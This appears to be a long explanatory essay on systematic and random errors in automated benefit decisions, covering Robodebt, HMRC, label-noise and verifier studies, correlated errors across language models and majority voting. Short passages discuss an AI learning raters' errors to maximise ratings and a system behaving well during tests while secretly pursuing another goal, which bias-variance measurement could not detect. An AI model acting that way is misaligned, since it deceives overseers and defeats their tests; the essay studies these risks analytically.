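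HMRC could have found the fault before the rollout. The pilot had an error rate of almost 80% in Northern Ireland, according to The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate*. An HMRC director told MPs that the pilot had probably looked at only 140 cases there, perhaps too few to reveal the fault. If both numbers are right, his explanation is weak, because 39% of enquiries in the pilot as a whole concerned eligible people, and chance could hardly raise that to 80% in a sample of 140. HMRC could also have consulted people who knew the area. The charity Advice NI said it would have warned HMRC about the risk if asked, according to The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*.

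In Australia, people spotted the error years before the government stopped making it. By the end of 2016, the public was heavily criticising the scheme. Whiteford says in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he warned about averaging in 2017, and that he thought "they can't possibly have done that". Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that the scheme survived several inquiries by oversight bodies and numerous tribunal decisions against averaging. The tribunal decided one person's case at a time, and the department kept using averaging on everyone else. Some recipients could not respond to the department's letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress.

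Until October 2019, the Council of State, the highest administrative court in the Netherlands, upheld the rule that a small mistake could cost a parent the whole benefit. Officials could therefore take the judgments against parents who appealed as proof that the rule was right. *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a report by Amnesty International, found that the officials who reviewed applications the model had scored as high-risk received no explanation of the score. They saw individual files, in which a bias against a group is very hard to recognise.

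A systematic error can also improve the figures an agency uses to judge its work. HMRC tracked the number of ineligible claims it found and the losses it prevented. An eligible family that gave up on the form would have counted towards both. In Robodebt, a person who paid a false debt added to the money recovered. Random errors in both directions would tend to cancel out in these figures, but a bias that takes money from claimants looks like a saving.

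At the benefits agency, a bias of €1 takes about €190,000 a week from claimants. If the agency finds the bias after ten weeks, claimants will have lost about €1.9 million. If it takes four and a half years, roughly as long as Robodebt lasted, they will have lost about €45 million.

Correcting the cause of a systematic error prevents the same mistake in new cases but doesn't repair earlier decisions. In the UK, flawed guidance led the Department for Work and Pensions to record 26,000 carers as having received too much carer's allowance, and the department pursued some of them for debts they didn't owe. The Public Accounts Committee heard that the department would have to spend about two years reviewing 200,000 cases to find the people harmed by the guidance.

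## Whether more capable AI systems err at random or systematically

A bias of a few cents per payment adds more to the benefits agency's net error than all its random errors combined. The agency therefore needs to know whether its AI system's errors are mostly random or mostly systematic, and whether that would change with a more capable system.

Systematic errors can enter during training, when a system learns from examples that people have labelled or rated. Training removes some of those people's mistakes and preserves others.

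### Learning from wrong labels

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues tested how many wrong labels an image classifier could tolerate, an experiment that Simplicia cites in Davis's dialogue. For each correctly labelled image, they added more images with randomly chosen labels. They trained neural networks on the mixture and tested them on new images with correct labels.

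The best network trained with 100 random labels for every correct one still recognised 91% of handwritten digits. A network trained with 10 random labels for every correct one correctly classified 85% of photographs of ten kinds of object.

The digits show why this works. A randomly chosen label is right one time in ten. If there are 20 random labels for each correct one, 21 labels on pictures of a seven will include about three "7"s and about two of each other digit. Six labels in seven are wrong, but "7" is still the most common. With only 21 labels, chance could easily reverse that order. With 21,000, "7" outnumbers each other digit by about 1,000, and chance typically changes the gap by only about 70. The random errors average out, as in the square-root law, and the network learns the correct label.

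Averaging takes more data when there is more noise. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, the networks needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. More powerful networks were also more accurate despite the noise. The simplest network scored only 40% with 100 random labels per correct one.

The researchers then made the wrong labels less random by assigning some wrong digits more often than others, still with 20 noisy labels for each correct one. This made little difference until the most common wrong label was about as common as the right one. Accuracy then fell sharply, from nearly 90% to about 50% according to readers of the paper's chart. A network choosing at random between two equally common labels would also score about 50%. The experiment didn't test a wrong label that was more common than the right one,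 but the network would presumably have learned the wrong label in that case.

The experiment also made the chance of a wrong label depend on the digit, but not on the particular picture. Officials who label benefit claims probably make more mistakes on complicated claims than on simple ones, and may make the same mistake on all claims of one type.

### Mistakes that most raters share

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects that AI built by current methods would kill everyone once it became powerful enough. One reason he gives in *AGI Ruin* is that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". If raters tend to score a confident wrong answer above a hesitant right one, for example, a system that learns to predict their scores well also learns that tendency, and a better learner would learn it more precisely.

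Yudkowsky concludes that a system that perfectly learned and maximised human ratings would kill the raters. This conclusion holds only if the system learns the raters' errors, looks for actions that people would wrongly rate highly, and is able to carry them out.

Some AI researchers regard the digit experiment as evidence against Yudkowsky, because labelling a fifth of all ones as sevens in the training data is a regular, easily described mistake that would hardly affect a network's accuracy. Others reply that the network does learn the mistake. It gives a picture of a one about an 80% chance of being a "1" and a 20% chance of being a "7", but the test counts only the likelier label, which hides the mistake. A system that chose its answers in proportion to those chances would label about a fifth of ones as sevens.

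The reply seems right about the experiment, in which no wrong label was ever more common than the right one. Yudkowsky's argument is most worrying where most raters make the same mistake, and the digit results are weak evidence about such cases.

The benefits agency could run into this problem if it trained its system on officials' past decisions. Suppose 5% of claims come from self-employed people, and officials underpay 60% of those claims by €100 because they misread a rule. They get 20% of all other claims wrong, by €100 in either direction. A system that perfectly learned the most common decision for each type of claim would get all the other claims right and all the self-employed claims wrong.

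The share of wrong decisions would fall from 22% to 5%, and the gross error over 10 million payments would fall from €220 million to €50 million. But the remaining errors would all be systematic, and the net error would rise from about €30 million to €50 million because the system underpays every self-employed claimant, while the officials underpaid only some.

### Systematic errors in language models

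Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, trained language models on labels that were mostly wrong. They used three sizes of Flan-T5, with 80 million to 780 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Even the largest is far smaller than today's leading models. Three simulated annotators each labelled a separate part of the multiple-choice data. One was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10%, so about 37% of the labels were correct.

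On questions with two options, every wrong label went to the same answer, so the wrong answer had the majority. On questions with four options, the wrong labels were split among three answers, each with about 21% of all labels, so the right answer was still the most common.

| Model | Two options, correct labels | Two options, noisy labels | Four options, correct labels | Four options, noisy labels |
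|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 53% | 51% | 44% | 30% |
| Medium | 68% | 46% | 60% | 49% |
| Large | 78% | 26% | 72% | 61% |

With two options, noisy labels reduced the large model's accuracy from 78% to 26%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. If it had reversed every answer it gave with correct labels, it would have scored 22%. The small model scored little better than guessing even with correct labels, so it had little ability to learn either the task or the errors. In this case greater capability made the result worse, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument. With four options, the large model did much better than the small one despite the noisy labels.

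But a model does not always learn the most common answer in its training labels. In another test, with four options per question, the researchers concentrated the errors on the option after the right one. Under their design, that wrong answer should have made up about 42% of the labels, against 37% for the right one. The large model still scored 58%. Perhaps it already knew many of the answers, and "choose the option after the right one" was hard to learn in a short training run. A model may therefore pick up a regular error only if the error is easy to learn as well as common.

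To correct for this, the researchers estimated each annotator's reliability during training and gave unreliable annotators less weight. This raised the large model's score on the two-option questions from 26% to 76%. It also raised the medium model's accuracy from 85% to 92% when real annotators of very mixed reliability labelled Wikipedia comments as personal attacks or not. But the method needs some annotators to be more reliable than others. If every official follows the same faulty guidance, differences between officials won't reveal the mistake.

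Developers also train language models by having them attempt tasks such as maths problems, while a program called a verifier marks each answer right or wrong. Suppose the verifier rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, at random. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1. The difference is

1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7

With a perfect verifier it would be 1. The signal the model receives is weaker but still favours correct answers. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, described verifier errors with two such rates and improved training by correcting for them.

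This calculation assumes that the verifier's mistakes depend only on whether the answer is right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls an error systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. The model can learn to produce that property, but it cannot learn to trigger a random error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found in controlled experiments that systematic errors could slow training, stop the model from improving beyond a certain point, or make its performance collapse. The outcome depended on the type of error, so the verifier's overall error rate was not enough to predict it.

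### Measuring how much of the error is random

Once a model is trained, researchers can test whether it makes the same mistake every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same questions repeatedly and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* here is the distance between the model's average answer to a question and the right answer. *Variance* measures how much its answers to that question differ between runs.

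Suppose a claim should be approved, and count each approval as 0 and each denial as 1. If the model denies the claim in a share q of its runs, its average answer is q. The squared bias is q² and the variance is q(1 − q), which add up to q. Hägele and his co-authors used the same calculation for programming tasks, where they scored each test of the model's code as passed or failed.

| Runs that give the wrong answer | Bias² | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
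|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.21 | 30% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The researchers define *error-incoherence* for a set of questions as the sum of the variances divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistakes every time, and close to 1 if nearly all its errors come from inconsistency.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being switched off. They ran each question at least 30 times. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they also varied the worked examples before the question between runs, so the variance includes some sensitivity to context as well as chance in the model's output.

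The most consistent result was that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Claude Sonnet 4's answer to one question about being disconnected switched between two options on almost every run, but the researchers had chosen that example for its unusually high variance.

Model size had no such consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As the models grew, variance's share of the remaining error fell on easy questions but stayed about the same or rose on the hardest, though the researchers describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy. They also trained very small models to imitate a step-by-step search for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As those models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance.

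The researchers collected 320 answers per science question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As expected in theory, the variance, which is the random part of the error, fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, and the bias stayed the same. Averaging ten answers would therefore reduce an error of 0.40 only to 0.31 if it were made up of 0.30 bias squared and 0.10 variance. An error of 0.05, made up of 0.01 bias squared and 0.04 variance, would fall to 0.014. So an agency that can ask for several answers before it acts has good reason to prefer errors that come from variance to errors that come from bias.

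The researchers infer from these results that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted reading French poetry, and lets the plant melt down.

### The dispute over the results

In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, one critic objects that the measure is variance as a share of the error, not the amount of error. A model that hardly ever went wrong would still have a high variance share if its bias were even smaller than its variance. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. The critic asks why a high share should reassure anyone that a very capable system won't pursue harmful goals.

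A researcher who worked on the paper agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results implied for alignment. In the revised text, Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence" and state that the measure is separate from the number of errors. In their updated summary, they describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

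The critic and one of the paper's authors still disagree about how to weigh the experiments on size. The critic says that in most of them, larger models were no less coherent than smaller ones, and dismisses several of the exceptions as noise. The author replies that two of three kinds of evidence show error-incoherence rising with intelligence. But one of those two is an experiment with very small models, and the other is a survey in which eleven people ranked AI models, animals, people and organisations by intelligence or coherence. Neither measures the errors of a large language model. The evidence from language models is mixed. It casts doubt on the idea that larger models always make more consistent errors, but doesn't show the opposite.

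The finding about longer reasoning has a possible confound, because models reason for longer on harder questions. More mistakes on those questions wouldn't by themselves raise the variance share. In the table above, the share falls as the model gives the wrong answer more often. So one reader was too quick to call the result obvious just because harder tasks lead to more mistakes.

To separate reasoning length from question difficulty, Hägele and his co-authors split each question's runs into a shorter half and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in both, but the longer runs had a noticeably higher variance share. Another critic suggests that the questions themselves may explain this, because a short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the answers, while longer arguments can lead to any of them. If so, the experiment shows that long reasoning and inconsistent errors occur together,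 but not that longer reasoning causes the inconsistency.

The most serious disagreement is about deception. The critic argues that the paper in effect assumes that no system behaves well during tests while secretly pursuing another goal. One of the paper's authors replies that such a system would have high bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is correct by the paper's definition, provided the measurement includes occasions when the system acts on its real goal. If the system behaves well throughout the test, its few errors may be random. The test would then show low bias and could not distinguish the system from a harmless one.

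### From the share of bias to its total

A system can become much more accurate while a larger share of its error becomes random. Suppose the agency measures errors in units of €100 and switches from the system whose error is 0.40 to the one whose error is 0.05. Suppose also that each system's bias has the same size and direction on every payment.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0.30 | 0.01 |
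| Variance | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Variance share | 25% | 80% |
| Bias per payment | €55 | €10 |
| Net error from bias, 10 million payments | €548 million | €100 million |
| Typical net error from variance | €100,000 | €63,000 |

The new system is better in every respect, and most of its remaining error is random. But its bias still adds about 1,600 times as much to the year's total as its variance does.

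The variance share shows how many payments it takes for the bias to catch up. By the formula in the previous section, the two contributions are equal after (σ/b)² payments, which is the variance divided by the bias squared. If s is the variance share, that number is

n = s / (1 − s)

If 80% of the error is random, random errors matter as much as the bias over only 4 payments (n = 4). If 99.9% is random, n is 999. For n to reach 10 million payments, the random share would have to be about 99.99999%. Knowing that a model's errors are "mostly random" is therefore little help in estimating the total error over a year.

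This depends on the biases having the same direction, and *The Hot Mess of AI* does not show whether they do. Hägele and his co-authors square the bias on each question before adding it up, which removes its sign. A model that is consistently €10 too low on every claim gets the same bias score as one that is consistently €10 too low on half the claims and consistently €10 too high on the other half.

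If the direction of the bias varied independently from claim to claim, the new system's net error would typically be only about €71,000, instead of €100 million. But if 55% of claims were €10 too low and 45% were €10 too high, the average would be €1 too low, and the net error would be about €10 million. Running every claim 30 times would not reveal this imbalance. The agency would have to compare the system's average answer for each claim with the correct amount and record whether it was too high or too low.

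Errors that recur on the same case can vary in direction from case to case. *Latent Coherence* (2026) illustrates this by testing whether seven newer models each gave probabilities that were consistent with one another. Suppose a model puts the chance that a claimant lives alone at 40%, and her chance of qualifying at 90% if she does and 20% if she doesn't. Her overall chance of qualifying should then be 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 20% = 48%. If the model answers 60% when asked directly, its answers are inconsistent by 12 percentage points.

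Two of the models came within about 2 points of consistency on average. The contradictions that persisted mostly differed from item to item and had no common direction, so no fixed correction could remove them. They could still serve as a warning, because answers with large contradictions had two to five times the error of consistent ones. The study measured consistency, not bias in decisions, so it is only indirect evidence about how an agency's errors would add up.

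Errors specific to one case may cancel out in the ministry's accounts, but they are still bad for the person concerned. If that person applies again, the system will make the same mistake, whereas an applicant refused because of random variation in the system's answers has some chance of a different result.

Biases are more likely to be in the same direction when they have a common source, such as a misread rule or a preference that most raters share. The tasks in *The Hot Mess of AI* largely exclude that source, because they have known answers and Hägele and his co-authors think the models' training objectives suited the tasks well. The researchers worry that if developers train a model towards a poorly chosen objective, the resulting bias would come to dominate the model's errors. Greater capability would reduce its other errors but would not bring the objective closer to what people wanted.

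## Errors shared by many copies or many models

When a benefits agency replaces its officials with an AI system, copies of the same software decide every claim. If the software misreads an unusual type of payslip, every copy makes the same mistake. The errors in different payments then tend to have the same sign, so the products e₁e₂ that dropped out of the square-root calculation no longer average zero.

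The *correlation* between two errors, ρ, measures how strongly they vary together. If the errors e₁ and e₂ average zero and have the same standard deviation σ, ρ is the average of their product e₁e₂ divided by σ². Independent errors have a correlation of 0, and errors that are always identical have a correlation of 1.

### How correlation limits averaging

Suppose every pair among n errors has the same correlation ρ. In the square of their sum, the n squares each average σ². There are also n(n − 1) products of two different errors, since each pair appears twice, and these each average ρσ². The variance of the sum is therefore

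nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²

The average error is the sum divided by n, so its variance is this figure divided by n²:

σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

Independent errors would give σ²/n. The *effective number of decisions* is the number of independent decisions that would average out as well as the correlated ones do:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) credits this formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling. Neighbours tend to give similar answers, so a pollster learns less from ten people in one street than from ten people in ten towns.

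As the number of decisions n grows, the effective number of independent decisions approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.01, the errors in 10 million decisions cancel out no better than those in about 100 independent ones.

| Correlation | Effective number of 10 million decisions | Typical net error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | €158,000 |
| 0.0000001 | 5 million | €224,000 |
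| 0.0001 | 10,000 | €5 million |
| 0.01 | 100 | €50 million |
| 0.1 | 10 | €158 million |
| 1 | 1 | €500 million |

A correlation of 0.01 would be almost impossible to notice in individual payments. If the errors follow a normal distribution, two of them have the same sign 50.3% of the time, compared with 50% if they were independent. Such a correlation arises if all errors in a given year share a common part, typically €5, in addition to each payment's own error of almost €50. Over 10 million payments, the common part adds up to €50 million.

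Within that year, the shared part of the error is a bias. The correlation applies beforehand, when the agency doesn't yet know whether a new version of the software will overpay or underpay.

The damage also depends on how many payments share a cause. Suppose 1,000 local offices make 10,000 payments each, and the correlation between errors is 0.01 within an office and zero between offices. The effective number of payments is then about 99 per office and 99,000 for the agency. The typical net error is €1.6 million, compared with €50 million if all the offices share one cause and the 0.01 correlation applies between all payments.

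### A thousand officials or one system

This gives human officials an advantage unrelated to their accuracy. Suppose 1,000 officials handle 10,000 payments each. Some are generous and some are strict, and their personal biases average zero across officials, with a standard deviation of €10.

An official who is €10 too generous overpays €100,000 in a year. Because the biases are independent, the totals for 1,000 officials partly cancel, leaving a typical net error of

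€100,000 × √1,000 = €3.2 million

Now suppose that one AI system makes all the payments and its bias has a standard deviation of only €1, a tenth of the officials'. Nothing offsets this bias, so the system's typical net error is €10 million. To match the officials, it would need a standard deviation of about 32 cents.

A typical official's bias moves a payment by €10, and the system's moves it by €1. A claimant would therefore do better with the system, even though the ministry's total would be further from the correct figure.

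This comparison assumes that the officials have nothing in common. In practice they attend the same training and follow the same handbook. The flawed guidance on carer's allowance in the UK, for example, gave officials a bias that they shared. If s is the standard deviation of a shared bias, the officials' average bias has a variance of

s² + 10²/1,000 = s² + 0.1

The system's variance is 1, so the system has the smaller net error once s exceeds √0.9, or about 95 cents.

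| Typical bias shared by all officials | Officials' typical net error | System's typical net error |
|---|---|---|
| None | €3.2 million | €10 million |
| €0.95 | €10 million | €10 million |
| €2 | €20 million | €10 million |
| €5 | €50 million | €10 million |

Whether the officials or the system would get closer to the right total therefore depends mainly on the size of the officials' shared bias, which few agencies know. A noise audit doesn't reveal that bias. A system trained on the officials' past decisions would learn it, so its net error would be about the same as theirs.

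### One model in many institutions

Agencies can also share errors with one another. In an *algorithmic monoculture*, many institutions rely on the same algorithm or similar ones. This can concentrate mistakes on fewer people without changing the average accuracy of the institutions' decisions.

Suppose a million households are each entitled to a €100 grant from each of three agencies, and each agency wrongly refuses 5% of the households. In one case the agencies use separate models whose errors are independent. In the other they use the same model, which makes the same mistake about a household each time.

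| | Separate models | Same model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Households that receive all three grants | 857,375 | 950,000 |
| Households that lose one grant | 135,375 | 0 |
| Households that lose two grants | 7,125 | 0 |
| Households that lose all three grants | 125 | 50,000 |

Every agency is 95% accurate in both cases. When the agencies all use the same model, more households get everything they are due, but 400 times as many get nothing. By the harm formula used earlier, the harm is 525 for one household that is €300 short and 375 in total for three households that are each €100 short.

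The main worry in the literature is about jobs. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) retells the case of Kyle Behm, whom one firm after another rejected. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition and lowered his rating because of it.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in about 4 million real applications to 156 employers. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that has applicants play online games and then recommends some of them. Employers typically reject the rest without looking at their applications. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendations. The pymetrics models rejected about 42% of applications on average, so ten independent decisions at that rate would leave only about 0.02% of people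 without a recommendation. That figure is rough because rejection rates differ between positions, but the researchers' baseline allowed for those differences and was also lower than the observed rate.

Few of these applicants were scored by exactly the same model twice, because pymetrics usually trained a separate model for each client, using the client's own employees as examples of success. But it stored each applicant's game results and reused them for up to 330 days. If someone played badly because of a headache, pymetrics would have used that result in every application they made during that period, turning a random error into a systematic one for that person.

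For comparison, the researchers analysed an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms with no single vendor in common. The share of applicants whom every firm rejected matched what independent decisions would produce. However, the experimenters had designed the applicants to be about equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ, and even independent recruiters would tend to reject the same weak ones. Bommasani and his co-authors also did not measure whether the games predict success at work, so their results show that rejections are correlated but do not establish that mistakes are.

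They also simulated applicants trying everywhere. None of the 939 applicants failed all 495 models, and even the least successful would have received 52 recommendations. With a more realistic range of applications, an applicant would need to submit 25 to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

Using different language models doesn't solve the problem either. Kim, Garg and colleagues (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025) had 20 models score real CVs against job descriptions. They then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a model picked at random, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so not all of the rejections were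 necessarily errors.

### Whether monoculture harms people overall

Monoculture may be less harmful than these figures suggest. If 30 firms each have one job, 30 people get jobs whichever models the firms use. When the firms all rank applicants alike, the favourites receive many offers and can choose among them. Kim and his co-authors simulated such a market and found that when every firm used the same model, the applicants who got jobs had employers they liked better on average, though this average leaves out everyone who didn't get a job. The firms did worse, because the applicants whom people had rated highest were less likely to be hired. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) analyses a different theoretical model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that market.

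These results depend on a fixed number of places. In a hiring market, a wrong rejection leaves the job open for someone else. But with most benefits, wrongly stopping one household's payment doesn't free up a payment for another. The results apply better to social housing, where a council has a fixed number of homes to give out.

### Voting and Condorcet's theorem

An agency might hope to restore independence by asking several models about each claim and taking the majority decision. The mathematical case for this goes back to Condorcet's *jury theorem* of 1785. The theorem assumes that an odd number of voters choose between two answers, that each voter is right with the same probability p, and that their errors are independent. If p is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. If p is below one half,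 its accuracy approaches zero.

If three voters are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time.

| Voters | Majority right if p = 70% | Majority right if p = 60% | Majority right if p = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 60% | 40% |
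| 3 | 78% | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 92% | 75% | 25% |
| 21 | 97% | 83% | 17% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 98% | 2% |

The theorem no longer holds if some claims are hard for every model. Suppose four claims in five are ordinary and the rest come from self-employed people. Each model gets 80% of the ordinary claims right and 30% of the self-employed claims, so its overall accuracy is still 70%. A majority vote of 101 models gets nearly all the ordinary claims right and nearly all the self-employed claims wrong, so it is right about 80% of the time, and adding more models doesn't help.

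The models in this example don't influence one another, and their errors on any given claim are independent. Over all claims, however, their errors have a correlation of 0.19, because a claim that one model gets wrong is more likely to be one of the hard ones.

Agreement then becomes much weaker evidence. If ten independent models with an accuracy of 70% all gave the same answer, they would be wrong about one time in 4,800. With the mixture of claims above, a unanimous answer is wrong about one time in 16. An agency that treats unanimity as near certainty would leave many wrong decisions unreviewed.

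### Programs by different authors

Engineers faced this question long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer uses the output that most of the programs produce. The method assumes that teams working separately make different mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two US universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random test cases.

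Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, more than one program failed, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Programs from both universities failed on the same tests, so the students had not copied from one another. Some of the shared faults came from natural misunderstandings of the problem. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong result in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one program overlooked a possible arrangement when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes to the conditions in which people develop software would probably do little to reduce such faults.

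Voting would have prevented most failures in the experiment, even though many people remember it as a refutation of N-version programming. The average program failed on about 700 of the million tests. The published counts imply that if one picked three of the programs at random, two or more of them would fail on about 37 tests on average. Voting among three programs would therefore have cut failures to about a nineteenth. This is a large gain, though far smaller than the theory predicted, since independent failures would have left only about one test on which the vote failed. No more than eight programs failed on any one test, so a majority of all 27 would have been right every time.

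Knight and Leveson wrote only that an N-version system may be less reliable than the theory predicts. They did not claim that the method fails, and they noted that their result might not hold for other programs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions of a program again, now that AI can write code cheaply.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

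Models from different companies also share mistakes. Kim and his co-authors measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, the models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

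Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This may be because accurate models rule out the absurd options, so when they are wrong they tend to choose the most plausible wrong answer. The researchers acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

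Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models with a different measure. Simply counting agreements would be misleading, because two accurate models agree most of the time just by being right. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and would choose the same wrong answer on 1.3%, which makes 65.3% agreement. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is

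(0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.42

This is the share of the possible extra agreement that they reach. The full measure also accounts for how much probability a model gives each option.

They compared each model with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. Mistakes were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. Both studies used multiple-choice questions, and mistakes in written decisions may overlap less, since a written decision can be wrong in many more ways.

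Better models make more similar errors, but that doesn't make them a worse choice. A majority vote of fifteen independent models that are each right 70% of the time is right 95% of the time. A single model that is right 95% of the time does equally well, even if every other model of its quality makes exactly the same mistakes. As models improve, however, an agency loses the extra benefit of consulting several of them.

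That benefit can be small when models judge other models' answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models from seven families carried only as much information as 2 to 2.5 independent votes, and it didn't meaningfully outperform its best member. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Choosing different models therefore reduces the overlap in errors but leaves much of it. This overlap also limits what a second model can add when it reviews the first one's decisions.

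### Voting on questions of Colombian law

The clearest test in a field close to government is *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), in which 15 models answered 305 four-option multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

| | Share of questions right |
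|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of the 15 models | 84.3% |
| Best model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| At least one model right | 98.4% |

If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote of 15 models with this average accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time. The actual vote still did better than 11 of the 15 models and almost ten percentage points better than the average one. Only the four best models beat it, and an agency can't identify those without testing the models on questions whose answers it knows. Manrique and his co-authors therefore understate the value of voting when they conclude that it doesn't help, and that more reliable answers must come from better models or from giving models authoritative sources.

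The researchers also interpret the 98.4% as a sign that the models' combined knowledge includes the answer, but no vote can extract it. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of the questions.

Some of the shared errors came from the test. Several questions referred to a document the models hadn't received, and others concerned rulings issued after the models were trained. An agency could fix such errors by supplying the missing text, which would help every model at once.

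### Asking one model many times

An agency can also ask one model the same question repeatedly. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this with quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee conference participants drank. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 such questions from 15 models and measured the errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high had an error of 1.

Over all the questions, two answers from the same model typically had an error correlation of 0.906. By the formula for the effective number, 30 answers are therefore worth

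30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) = 1.1

independent answers. Averaging 30 answers reduced the typical model's error by only 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. As with o4-mini in *The Hot Mess of AI*, averaging removed the differences between runs and left the mistake that the model made every time.

Raising the temperature to make the answers more random didn't help much. It increased the differences between runs, but averaging removed them, and the error of a group of answers changed by about 1% at most.

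Different models did somewhat better. Answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.591, so one answer from each of 30 such models would be worth about 1.7 independent answers. Mixing five models of similar accuracy gave an error 6.6% lower than asking each of them repeatedly. But none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than the most accurate model alone.

All 15 models also overestimated on average, so combining them did not reduce the overall bias. Each one overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. A benefits system with the same pattern would overpay small claims and underpay large ones, and the two errors could partly cancel out in the agency's accounts, making them harder to notice.

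These were fairly small models that anyone can download, and they answered without extended reasoning, so leading systems may do better. Repetition did help on a short set of questions about how many objects a container holds, where differences between runs made up more of the error. One model reduced its error by 21.7%. An agency could test how often repetition helps with its own claims by running a few hundred claims with known answers 20 times each and counting how many wrong decisions the majority answer corrects.

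### Models that see one another's answers

Fortuna and Bertalanič also let copies of the same model read one another's answers and revise their own over two further rounds. In groups of five, disagreement fell by 93%, but the error their answers shared barely changed. In a separate run, copies that revised their answers alone gained about as much accuracy as those that read one another's, but did not converge. An official who saw five copies of a model agree on a figure after discussion would therefore have little more reason to believe it than before. The researchers drew no conclusion about discussion between different models, because a software fault had garbled some of the answers those models saw.

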